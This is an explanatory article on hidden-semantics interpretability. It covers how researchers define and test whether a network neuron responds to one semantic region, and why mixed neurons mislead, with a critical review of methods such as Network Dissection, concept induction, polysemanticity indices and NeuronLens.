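# Hidden-semantics interpretability and the goal of one semantic region per neuron

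## Hidden neurons, activation maps and what a single-region response is

A neural network that classifies images takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "bicycle". Between the input and the output are several hidden layers of neurons, small computing units that turn the numbers from the previous layer into new numbers. Designers don't decide what each hidden neuron represents. Training adjusts the weights of all the neurons together until the labels are correct, and researchers have to work out afterwards what a given neuron represents, if anything. This branch of research is called hidden-semantics interpretability, and a typical explanation is "this neuron responds to wheels".

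Such explanations are easiest to give when a neuron responds to one kind of semantic region, an area of an image that people would name as one thing, such as a wheel, a head or a stretch of grass. A neuron that responds to both heads and car doors has no short description, and an observer can't tell from its activity alone which of the two is present. Researchers have therefore made one semantic region per neuron a goal. Some search trained networks for neurons that meet it, and others train networks so that more neurons do. Their definitions of "one" vary, which affects which neurons meet the goal.

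### From pixels to an activation map

In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give a toy example of a neuron with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron multiplies them by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.666. It then applies a fixed rule, here the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A neighbouring neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets about −3.02 from the same inputs, so it outputs zero. A neuron's output is called its activation, and researchers say that a neuron "fires" when its activation is high.

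Most of the evidence on this subject comes from convolutional neural networks, which apply the same arithmetic to one small window of the image at a time. A neuron in such a network is a filter, a small block of weights. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) explains that if a filter is five pixels wide and five high, each window of a colour image holds 5 × 5 × 3 values, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue component. The network multiplies these 75 values by the filter's 75 weights, adds up the products, applies ReLU and records the result. It then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation with the same weights until it has covered the image.

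The results form a grid called the activation map, or feature map in many papers. Its values are high where the window held something close to the pattern in the weights, and low or zero elsewhere. In deeper layers, the input is the stack of maps from the previous layer. Each filter has a separate set of weights for each map in the stack and sums the results into one new map. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet image-classification challenge, has five convolutional layers with 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 filters, and each filter produces one map per image.

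Researchers define "neuron" differently. Some use the word for a single position on the map and call the whole map a channel, as Feucht and Bau note. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, use it more broadly and count a whole filter as a neuron. The broad sense is the practical one for hidden semantics because every position on a map shares the same weights, so asking what one position responds to means asking what the filter responds to.

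Maps shrink as the network gets deeper because the layers sample their input more and more coarsely. To display a map, researchers enlarge it to the picture's size and overlay it. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, laid dark shading over each picture and made it more transparent where the activation was higher, so the active area stood out in its surroundings.

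The receptive field of a position in an activation map is the region of the input image that its value depends on. In the first layer, it is the size of the filter. Every further layer widens it, and subsampling multiplies it. Twenty layers of 3 × 3 filters without subsampling give a receptive field 41 pixels on a side.

Pixels near the centre of that field influence the output more than pixels near the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured each pixel's influence by the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. Many paths through the layers connect a central pixel to the output, but very few connect a pixel at the edge, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian, a bell curve. For *n* layers of *k* ×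 *k* filters with equal weights and no ReLU, its standard deviation is the square root of *n*(*k*² − 1)/12. This is about 3.7 pixels in the twenty-layer case, so about 95 per cent of the influence along either axis comes from the middle 15 of the 41 pixels.

Luo and colleagues call the area with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. It grows only with the square root of depth, while the full field grows in proportion to depth, so it covers a smaller share of the full field as layers are added. In their simulations, the fitted growth exponent was 0.56, close to the theoretical 0.5. They also found that the effective field can start small in an untrained network and widen during training, so the formula is a poor guide to its exact size in a trained network. The term can confuse readers because *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*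 uses it for the entire area that could possibly influence the neuron, which Luo and colleagues call the theoretical receptive field.

A bright spot on an activation map therefore gives only a rough location for whatever activated the filter, and the object's outline has to come from another source. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested the filters of an AlexNet as detectors for 105 kinds of object part, using the receptive field of each peak on the map as the predicted location of the part. In the fifth layer, that field covers most of the object. The best filter for each part had a mean average precision of only 6.1 across parts, on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises missed parts and false alarms. When they trained a correction that shifted and resized the predicted box for each filter and part, the figure rose to 19.0. A filter can thus respond reliably to a cat's ear while its receptive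 field covers the whole cat.

### Hidden semantics among other explanations

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) defines interpretability as the ability to provide explanations in terms a human understands, and sorts these explanations into four types by explanatory power.

The weakest type of explanation is the example, a training photograph that the network represents in a similar way, or one whose removal from the training data would have changed its answer. Attribution comes next and divides the credit for the answer among the pixels, usually as a heat map over the photograph. Hidden semantics explains the inside of the network by finding that certain neurons respond to heads and others to feet. The strongest type is a logical rule, such as "if it has whiskers and pointed ears, then it is a cat". The less the reader has to add, the stronger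 the explanation. A heat map over a cat's ears becomes an explanation only when the reader recognizes the highlighted area as ears. Hidden semantics provides the word, but only for one part of the network, and doesn't explain how the parts combine to produce an answer.

The survey separates local explanations, which concern a single input, from global ones, which concern the network's behaviour over all inputs. Attribution is mostly local, while hidden semantics is global by definition, which makes its claims harder to establish. Ten pictures of heads are not enough to show that a neuron responds to heads, because the claim covers every image the network might receive.

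Methods can also be passive or active. Passive methods study a trained network as it is, for example by searching for the input that activates a neuron most strongly, or by measuring how much its activation map overlaps with regions that people have labelled. Active methods change the network's design or training to make its neurons easier to interpret, most often by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The survey's 2021 chart of the field lists several passive methods under hidden semantics but only one active method, the network introduced in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017). This imbalance matters for definitions because an active method has to build a definition of "single" into training, while a passive method can describe whatever it finds, including mixtures.

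### Three properties under one name

"Single response" can refer to three properties. Spatial singleness means that the neuron is active in at most one place on any image. Semantic consistency means that the places where it is active contain the same kind of thing from one image to the next. Class selectivity means that the neuron is active only on images of one class, such as cats. A neuron can have any one of these properties without the other two.

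| What the neuron fires on | One place per image | Same kind of thing across images | One class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat's head in one image, a car's front in the next | yes | no | no |
| Grass | no | yes | no |
| Wheels, on cars and bicycles alike | no | yes | no |
| The head and the leg of a cat, and nothing on other animals | no | no | yes |
| The head of a cat, and nothing else | yes | yes | yes |

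The neuron for cats' heads and car fronts would do very well on a test that checked only for compact activation maps. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a real filter with a similar fault in AlexNet's fifth layer. It fired on wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. They also found filters for grass, road and sky in the same layer. A grass filter responds across a broad area of the picture and for most kinds of object photographed outdoors, so it is neither localized nor class selective, yet its meaning is clear. Their wheel filters worked on both cars and bicycles. It would be odd to count that against them, since they detect the same part on both vehicles. Zhang, Wu and Zhu use the cat filter that fires on head and leg to illustrate how filters in ordinary networks mix different parts. If that filter stayed silent on every other animal, it would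 be class selective, but its firing still wouldn't show whether it had found a head or a leg.

Consistency is the hardest of the three to check, and the AlexNet study shows why. For each of 256 filters and each of 16 object classes, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed an annotator the ten pictures of that class with the strongest activations and asked whether the highlighted areas covered the same concept in at least seven. On average, 7 per cent of the filters passed as detectors of a semantic part, 3 per cent as detectors of background and 10 per cent as detectors of something else, such as a colour or a piece of a part. Most filters matched nothing the annotators could name. But each question covered only one class, so the filter for wheels, legs and paws can pass the test separately for cars, cows and cats. Only a comparison of the answers across classes reveals that it has no single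 meaning. The 7 per cent therefore measures consistency within a class, and the share of filters with one meaning across all classes could be lower.

Looking only at the ten strongest pictures also makes the filters seem better than they are. Annotators judged that 59 of the 105 labelled parts had a matching filter. When the researchers counted every instance in the dataset, along with false alarms, only 34 parts passed, even with combinations of filters allowed. A neuron may respond to wheels at its strongest activations and to various things at half strength, so a claim of consistency should state the range of activation it covers.

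Zhang, Wu and Zhu combine the three properties into one requirement that each filter represent a part found in only one category of object and fire on a single region of that object. Their training loss has one term that favours activity on a single category and another that favours activity in a single place. Neither term compares what the filter fired on in different images, so consistency has to follow from the other two properties and from the filter applying the same weights to every image. The table gives reason for caution about that step, because a filter that fired once per cat, on the head in some pictures and on the tail in others, would satisfy both terms.

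Their requirement also rules out neurons for wheels and grass. It rests on the assumption that shapes which recur across an image are more likely to be low-level textures than parts. This is reasonable for fur or brickwork but not for wheels, windows and legs, so a network trained to meet the requirement loses some of the most interpretable neurons that ordinary training produces. For explanation, semantic consistency is the property to require. Having a compact activation map and responding to only one class make a neuron easier to check, but a neuron can lack both properties and still represent one concept.

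None of the three properties concerns the neuron's effect on the network's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, includes such an effect in its example of a neuron for the word "blue", which should be active on "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and shift the output towards or away from blue things when manipulated. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured this kind of effect by setting the map of one filter at a time to zero and recording how far the score for each class fell. On average, only 9 of the 256 filters made a clear difference to a given class. About 40 per cent of those responded to a semantic part, a far larger share than among filters in general, but 18 per cent matched no concept at all, which suggests that a neuron can affect the answer without having a meaning that anyone can name.

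### Where one concept ends

Judging consistency still requires a rule for what counts as "the same kind of thing". On a face seen from the front, a neuron for eyes fires in two places. Zhang, Wu and Zhu suggest that the left and right eyes may need separate filters, since their surroundings are mirror images rather than identical. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues instead merged parts in their labels, combining the front-left and back-left wheels of a car into "car wheel", and the upper and lower arm into "arm". Under their labels, a neuron that fires on every wheel of a car is a good wheel detector, but the same neuron would be a mixture of several detectors if each wheel were treated as a separate part, like the two eyes.

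Objects that are related but don't look alike are harder still. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) examined LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes images and text as input, and found a neuron that responds to "airplane" and "airport" in both. They class it as monosemantic (having one meaning), but concede that a reader could count either two concepts or one, aviation. In the same passage they class a neuron for doughnuts and carrots as polysemantic (having several unrelated meanings), although "food" covers these at least as well as "aviation" covers aeroplanes and airports. Their neuron for people and brackets is a safer example of polysemanticity, because no ordinary word covers both.

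In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a study of language models, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) propose a category between monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons is "faceted", because its triggers share a meaning, while one that fires on dice and on poetry is polysemantic. They admit that the distinction is subjective for now, because nobody has defined what counts as sharing a meaning. *MonoQPM* (2026), a method for splitting mixed neurons, defines polysemanticity as activation on "entirely unrelated concepts", so the distinction still depends on what counts as unrelated.

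Researchers decide whether a neuron responds to one semantic region or several either by judgement or by a numerical cut-off. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) groups a unit's responses to greenhouses and vegetable gardens under the single theme of plants, but lists a unit for mountains and highways as polysemantic. Most people would probably agree with these judgements. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) uses a cut-off. Its method proposes several labels for a neuron and compares them with CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common space where similar meanings lie close together. If the labels' similarity exceeds 0.81, the method keeps only the top ones. This cut-off has the advantage of being the same for every neuron, but with the same network, a cut-off of 0.75 would leave some neurons with fewer labels, and 0.9 would leave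 some with more.

The same problem arises with the parts of a single object. PASCAL-Part, the dataset behind the AlexNet study, has a label "bottle body" that covers nearly the whole bottle, but the annotators labeled filters as responding to the base, the neck or the shoulder. For animals, they preferred "belly" and "back" to the dataset's "torso". Some filters fired on only the bottom of a bicycle wheel, and one fired on a bird's wing together with its tail. That last filter counts as a mixture if the available labels are "wing" and "tail", but as a single-region neuron if they include "rear of the bird". Similarly, a neuron for the whole bird would fail a test that lists only parts but pass one that includes objects.

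A neuron can also respond to less than the available word covers. Feucht and Bau relay a suggestion from Gurnee and colleagues that a small language model might have one feature for text in capitals, where a larger model has separate neurons for acronyms, constants in program code and shouting on the internet. Each of the three would respond to one thing but miss most of what the label "capitals" covers. This is consistent with the goal of one region per neuron, which requires each neuron to have one meaning but allows several neurons to share a meaning.

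Some neurons may respond to a single thing that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be recognised across contexts, and treats only some concepts as human-readable. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had allowed for the same possibility, suggesting that their filter for wheels, legs and paws might respond to some higher-order pattern that humans are unaware of. All three are found at the bottom of the thing they carry. If the filter detects that shared property, it responds to one concept, although people see it as responding to several. But an explanation has to be in terms that people understand, so for hidden semantics such a neuron counts as mixed until someone can name what it responds to.

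Whether a response counts as "single" therefore depends on the vocabulary, a chosen list of concepts at a chosen level of detail. These vocabularies vary widely. Lee and colleagues describe one method that compares neurons with regions labelled in advance and another that matches them against 20,000 common English words. They point out that labelled regions give accurate explanations only if the set of concepts is comprehensive, which is difficult to achieve. The goal is still testable if researchers fix the list before they look at the neuron, because the claim that it responds to one item on the list can then turn out false. If they choose the words afterwards, almost any neuron can pass, since someone can always propose "food" for the doughnuts and carrots.

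## Why mixed responses undermine interpretation

Networks often have more concepts to represent than neurons, which is one reason a single neuron can respond to several concepts. People who explain a network through its neurons read a neuron's activity as evidence that a particular concept is present. When a neuron responds to several concepts, its activity doesn't show which one is present. Anything that relies on this reading can therefore go wrong, including the neuron's label, the account of how it connects to other neurons, and any edit that switches it off.

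Suppose a neuron fires on both heads and car doors. Out of 1,000 photographs, 100 show a head, another 100 show a car door, and none shows both. The neuron fires on 90 of the heads, 90 of the doors and nothing else. It detects 90 per cent of the heads, but only half of the 180 photographs that activate it show one, so anyone who treats its firing as a sign of a head will be wrong half the time. A neuron that fired only on heads could detect just as many of them without false positives.

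The figure of one half depends on heads and doors being equally common. In 1,000 street photographs with 20 heads and 180 doors, the same neuron fires on 18 heads and 162 doors, so only one activation in ten means a head. In Bayes' rule, the neuron's firing rate cancels if it is the same for both concepts, so the odds of a head against a door are the same after it fires as before. Its activity shows that one of the two is probably present but doesn't help determine which. Its inactivity is more useful because it is good evidence against both concepts. In the first set, only 10 of the 820 photographs that leave the neuron inactive show a head.

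This ambiguity is a problem for the observer but not necessarily for the network. Later layers receive the whole layer's output at once, so a second neuron that fires on wheels could show whether the first is responding to a head or a door. An observer could use the second neuron too, but would first have to know what it responds to.

Mixed responses also make the connections between neurons harder to interpret. In *Zoom In* (2020), an essay on how the features of image networks combine, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections that can't be considered individually. The network stores only one weight for all 25. If the head-and-door neuron has a positive weight into a neuron for cats and lorries, training may have produced that weight because heads go with cats, because doors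 go with lorries, or both. The same weight also makes doors count towards cats, an effect that other neurons may or may not cancel. With a third five-meaning neuron in the chain, there are 125 paths to consider.

Edits raise the same problem. Switching off the neuron to make the network ignore heads also removes what it contributed about doors.

### Confirmed labels that mislead

A neuron's label can pass a statistical check and still be a poor guide to what is in the picture. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and highways, using photographs from ADE20K, a dataset that lists the objects in each picture. They examined 64 neurons in a late layer where each neuron produces one number for the whole picture instead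 of a map. For each neuron, they gathered the photographs that activated it most strongly and those that barely activated it. A logic program then searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for the ones that best separated the two groups.

The researchers used the best category as the neuron's proposed label and tested it on up to 200 new pictures from a Google Images search for that label. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80 per cent of these pictures activated the neuron, regardless of how often other pictures also activated it. They confirmed labels for 20 neurons, and 19 of these also passed a significance test on held-back pictures. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated the procedure in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, using a different network and another set of scene photographs, SUN2012. They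 confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the significance test.

The table gives held-out results for six labels that passed both tests, including some that the program ranked second or third for their neuron. The last column is calculated from the two before it using Bayes' rule, assuming that one picture in ten shows the labelled thing.

| Label | Photographs | Active on pictures of it | Active on other pictures | Chance that it is present when the neuron is active |
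|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | ADE20K | 91.49% | 27.75% | 27% |
| Building, dome | ADE20K | 90.48% | 78.05% | 11% |
| Central reservation | ADE20K | 97.50% | 85.42% | 11% |
| Mountain | ADE20K | 100.00% | 89.46% | 11% |
| Crosswalk | SUN2012 | 95.00% | 22.94% | 32% |
| Fence | SUN2012 | 100.00% | 78.73% | 12% |

If 10 per cent of pictures contain a domed building, the probability rises only to 11 per cent when the "building, dome" neuron is active. The crosswalk neurons are much better, but if crosswalks were equally common, most of these neurons' activations would still be false alarms. The rows for central reservations and mountains belong to the same neuron, so the procedure confirmed two unrelated labels for it. In the SUN2012 study, 16 of the 29 neurons that passed both tests were active on more than half of the other pictures.

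The significance test doesn't prevent this because it only ranks the activations from both groups of pictures and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The "building, dome" neuron responds somewhat more strongly to its own pictures (*p* = 0.002), but two groups can differ reliably and still overlap a lot. For the same neuron, the simpler label "building" failed the test (*p* = 0.10).

The rates also depend on what counts as active. Dalal and colleagues state that a picture had to reach at least 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum activation to count, but their own figures rule this out. The crosswalk neuron's maximum was 10.90, so the threshold would be 8.72, yet 91 per cent of the crosswalk pictures supposedly reached it with a median activation of only 4.13. A later version of the study, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024), reports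 the same rates but says only that the pictures "activate" the neuron. A third paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), lists the same percentages under activation above zero. The rates therefore almost certainly count any activation at all. The SUN2012 figures also fit this reading. One neuron for snowy mountains counted as active on 53 per cent of the other pictures, although its median activation was 0.23 on those and 5.99 on pictures of snowy mountains.

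Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct responses. The "other" pictures came from searches for the remaining labels, which included "skyscraper", so some of them surely show buildings. In the error-margin study, Dalal and colleagues also used ADE20K photographs, after paid annotators had added missing object labels. The "building, dome" neuron was active for 26 per cent of the ADE20K photographs without its label, compared with 78 per cent of the Google pictures without it. The crosswalk neuron's rate fell only from 28 to 21 per cent.

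That paper describes the underlying problem in terms from information retrieval. Recall is the share of a concept's pictures that activate the neuron, and precision is the share of activating pictures that show the concept. The 2023 study confirmed labels on high recall alone. To address this, the researchers give each label an "error margin", the share of pictures without the concept that activate the neuron beyond a given strength. For a neuron labelled "buffet", it is 12.4 per cent at one fifth of the maximum activation. This is a false-alarm rate, and precision also depends on how common buffets are, so the margin doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that at most about 12 per cent of detections are wrong. If one picture in a hundred shows a buffet and the neuron detects every one, about 92 per cent of its detections are wrong.

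Raising the activation threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. For "building, dome", the false-alarm rate on Google pictures falls from 78 per cent to 45, 15 and 3 per cent as the threshold rises from zero to 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the maximum activation. For the crosswalk neuron, the 40 per cent threshold is 4.36, which is above its median activation on crosswalk pictures, so it misses more than half of them. At that threshold, its false-alarm rate is 1.5 per cent on Google pictures but 9.8 per cent on ADE20K photographs, so the Google result overstated how well the threshold would prevent false alarms on ADE20K.

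Another option is to combine neurons. One of the skyscraper neurons is active on 99 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 55 per cent of others. Four related neurons are all active together on 81 per cent of skyscraper pictures and 13 per cent of others. Combining them is more precise, but the label then applies to the group rather than to any one neuron.

### Telling a mixture from a broad response

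A high false-alarm rate doesn't prove that a neuron is mixed. The "building, dome" neuron might respond to several unrelated things, or to one broad property such as straight edges against the sky. Distinguishing these cases requires checking whether the other inputs that activate the neuron fall into separate groups. This check is also the first step in splitting the neuron.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, turn this comparison into a score. They use CLIP to convert each of the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron into 512 numbers. An algorithm then groups similar patches into two to five clusters, and the score combines three kinds of evidence about these clusters.

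The first measure is the silhouette score. For each patch, *a* is the average distance to the other patches in its cluster and *b* is the average distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. The score, (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), is close to 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. The second measures how well the clusters match the dataset's class labels, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. For the third, Gupta and Kumar compare the average of each cluster with 1,602 text prompts and measure the gap in fit between the best prompt and the runner-up. A wide gap suggests that the cluster has a clear name.

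All three scores can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar recompute each one on 20 null versions of the data, which lack the structure in question. They count how many standard deviations the real score lies above the mean of the null scores, then convert the result to a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means chance. The index is the product of the three values. A neuron at chance on all three gets 0.125, and a low value on any one lowers the index.

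Gupta and Kumar applied the index to a ResNet-50, an image classifier with four stages of layers. In the last stage, the index distinguished real neurons from null ones almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.987, where 0.5 would be guessing. The top patches for one high-scoring neuron split 54 to 46 between column-like shapes and foliage, while a neuron for dog faces scored lower. Scores were higher in the fourth stage than in the third, which they interpret as polysemanticity growing with depth.

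The way the index is built gives reasons to doubt that interpretation. If a neuron responds to wheels, and its patches form one cluster from cars and another from bicycles, it would do well on the first two scores even though it responds to only one kind of part. The third score measures whether each cluster has a clear name, but not whether the names differ. Since deeper layers respond to things that are easier to name, the index could rise with depth even if neurons there were no more mixed.

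The calibration of the geometric score also can't work as described. Its null rotates all the patches together in CLIP's space, which preserves every distance between them. The clusters therefore don't change, and the real score should be no better than the null scores. But Gupta and Kumar report perfect separation on this component, so they probably did something other than what they describe.

The ranking of individual neurons is also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gives a ranking that has a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original. Replacing the text model gives a correlation of 0.21 for the naming score. The index may support comparisons between layers, but it is weak evidence about any particular neuron. By design, it also misses concepts that activate a neuron only moderately.

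Gupta and Kumar tested whether the clusters matter causally by replacing the most activating patch in an image for 10 high-scoring neurons. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the neuron's typical range. Patches from the neuron's other cluster or from an unrelated neuron lowered it. A matching patch placed elsewhere in the image had almost no effect. They take this as confirmation that the neuron responds to the content of the clusters. The results do show that content and position matter, but if the neuron responded equally to both clusters, a patch from the other one should have kept its activation high, since that patch was also among its 50 strongest. The drop suggests that a patch activates the neuron only in suitable surroundings, or that the two clusters aren't independent triggers.

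In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect a neuron's most activating images, crop each to the part that mattered most for the activation, and embed the crops with a model such as CLIP. SemanticLens represents the neuron by the average of these embeddings, for which about 30 examples are enough, and people can then search a network for neurons that match a word. It also computes a separate polysemanticity score from the embedded examples, which is necessary because averaging hides mixtures. If half the examples point in one direction and half at right angles to it, the average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both, so a search for either concept could return the neuron without any sign of the other. Like the Polysemanticity Index, the method uses only the strongest activations.

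### Reading the strength of the activation

The head-and-door example treated the neuron as either active or inactive. If heads produced activations around 2 and doors around 6, we could tell from the strength which was present, and the second step of the argument would fail. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) report in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that something like this happens in language models.

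They studied BERT and GPT-2, two older models they had trained further for each task, and Llama-3.2-3B, which they gave only a few examples. Their concepts were the categories of labelled texts, such as world news, sport, business and technology in the AG-News dataset. They counted a neuron as polysemantic if it was among the 30 per cent with the highest average activation, ignoring sign, for more than one category. This definition is loose because a neuron with a large and nearly constant output would qualify for every category. They plotted the activations for each neuron and category and found roughly bell-shaped curves with different centres.

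NeuronLens assigns a category the range from 2.5 standard deviations below its mean to 2.5 above, which covers about 98.8 per cent of a bell curve. To test the ranges, the researchers tried to erase one category from a model at its second-to-last layer. They selected half of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and 30 per cent in Llama, then set them to zero either always or only when the activation fell within the category's range. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points and the share of category comparisons in which the two curves overlapped by less than 25 per cent.

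| Model and dataset | Erased category: whole neuron / range | Other categories: whole neuron / range | Comparisons with under 25% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 / −26.1 | +1.2 / +1.3 | 52% |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 / −84.9 | −15.5 / −6.3 | 23% |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 / −78.2 | −15.4 / −1.5 | 67% |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 / −93.5 | −66.0 / −48.4 | 18% |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 / −98.6 | −91.2 / −66.3 | 27% |

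The whole-neuron figures are direct evidence that editing mixed neurons damages concepts other than the target. Restricting the edit to a range erases the target almost as well and damages other concepts less. It also does less harm to Llama's general language ability. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when the researchers erased AG-News categories using whole neurons, but only to 8.0 when they used ranges. Part of this advantage comes simply from the range method setting fewer values to zero.

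In GPT-2 on DBPedia-14, a dataset of encyclopedia topics, the edit has little effect on the other categories, but in Llama they still lose about half to two thirds of their accuracy. Overlap can't be the only reason, since GPT-2 on AG-News has about as much overlap as Llama on DBPedia-14 and loses far less accuracy. Haider and colleagues suggest that a model not trained for the specific task is more vulnerable to such edits. They also concede that their method can't separate the concepts completely because the ranges overlap. On a dataset of emotions, only 4 per cent of Llama's comparisons had less than 25 per cent overlap, while 42 per cent had more than 75 per cent. In GPT-2, the curves began to separate only around the fifth or sixth of its twelve layers.

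The width of the ranges makes the problem worse. If two categories have equally wide curves with centres two standard deviations apart, about 69 per cent of the second category's activations fall inside the first one's range. The ranges are fully separate only when the centres are at least five standard deviations apart.

NeuronLens works as an answer to the second step of the argument for some neurons in some models. It also relies on every text in these datasets belonging to exactly one of a few known categories, which leaves only a few possible explanations for an activation of a given strength. But a photograph can contain a head and a car door together, along with many things that nobody has labelled. Labels in image networks can also change with activation strength, but the text results don't show that the activation bands in those networks are narrow enough to identify a region.

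The range method reduces the damage from edits but does not remove it. It changes little for connections, because a connection multiplies the neuron's output by the same weight however strongly the neuron activates. Even if the bands were perfectly separate, a researcher would still have only one number to explain all 25 pairings of meanings.

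## Scoring a neuron by the overlap of its activation map with a labelled region

The crosswalk and buffet figures record only whether the neuron was active on each picture. An activation map also shows where in the picture it was active. If somebody has outlined every dog in a set of photographs, researchers can score how well the outlines match the area where a neuron is active. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built the standard procedure around IoU in *Network Dissection*, and later researchers have modified the procedure or proposed replacements.

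### The Network Dissection procedure

The procedure needs pictures with labelled pixels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing datasets into one called Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"). It has 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to outlined regions, but scene and texture labels cover the whole picture. A program assigned the colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers dropped words of position such as "left".

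They then treat each neuron as if its task were to outline one concept:

1. Run every picture through the network and collect the neuron's activation maps. Find the value that only 0.5 per cent of the positions in all these maps exceed. This is the neuron's activation threshold, *T*.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the label masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between the old values with blends of them.
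3. Mark every position at or above *T* as active. This gives a mask *M*(*x*) for each picture *x*.
4. Compare *M*(*x*) with *L*(*x*), the mask of one concept, and add up the areas over all pictures before dividing:

   IoU = Σ |*M*(*x*) ∩ *L*(*x*)| / Σ |*M*(*x*) ∪ *L*(*x*)|

5. Repeat this for every concept and take the one with the highest IoU as the neuron's label. If that IoU is above 0.04, count the neuron as a detector.

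Because the sums run over the whole dataset, a neuron that outlines three dogs perfectly but misses the other dogs scores low. Activity on pictures without dogs also lowers the score by enlarging the union. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by counting the different labels among its detectors.

"Network Dissection" does not derive its IoU cut-off of 0.04. It reports that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, which is enough for its main purpose of comparing networks. The cut-off is also well above chance, since a mask of random positions covering 0.5 per cent of the dataset would have an expected IoU of at most 0.005 with a concept of any size.

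To check the labels, crowd workers viewed 15 patches from the strongest activations of each neuron they assessed in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, and judged whether the label described most of them. Among neurons for which people had already found a valid description, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the labels in the fifth layer but only 37 per cent in the first. They accepted 91 and 82 per cent of the descriptions written by people for those layers. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method, add that the labels for textures were less convincing. Some disagreements were about wording, such as "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines".

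### What a given score can mean

The highest possible IoU depends on how much of the dataset the concept covers. Suppose the active mask covers 0.5 per cent of all positions and dogs cover 1 per cent. If a neuron is active only on dogs, it shares 0.5 per cent of positions with them, and the union is the whole dog area, so its IoU is at most 0.5. If the neuron instead divides its activity equally between dogs and car doors, it shares 0.25 per cent of positions with the dogs, and the union is 0.5 + 1 − 0.25 = 1.25 per cent. Its IoU can still reach 0.2, five times the threshold, although half of its activity is on car doors. If a concept covers 5 per cent of positions, even a perfectly selective neuron with the same mask size can't exceed 0.1.

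| Share of positions that the concept covers | IoU if all activity is on the concept | IoU if half of it is | Share of activity on the concept that gives 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 8% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 12% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 42% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 100% |

These cases are simplified. Enlarging a map can change the share of active positions, and a coarse map spills over the edges of small objects, which lowers the score of a selective neuron. The cases still show that a neuron can pass 0.04 without responding to a single kind of region, since a neuron can pass for dogs with only about an eighth of its activity on them. The bottom row shows the opposite error, where a neuron for something as widespread as sky could be perfectly selective and still never count as a detector.

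Keeping only one label per neuron also hides mixtures. If car doors also cover 1 per cent of positions, the mixed neuron scores 0.2 for both concepts. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one neuron can detect several concepts, but they keep only the highest-scoring label, so they would count this neuron as an ordinary dog detector. Among the best-matching neurons they illustrate, one in GoogLeNet is active on horses and dogs, and another is active on jets and white ellipsoids. They describe these as generalisations of a concept, which is plausible for the horses and dogs but harder to accept for the jets and ellipsoids.

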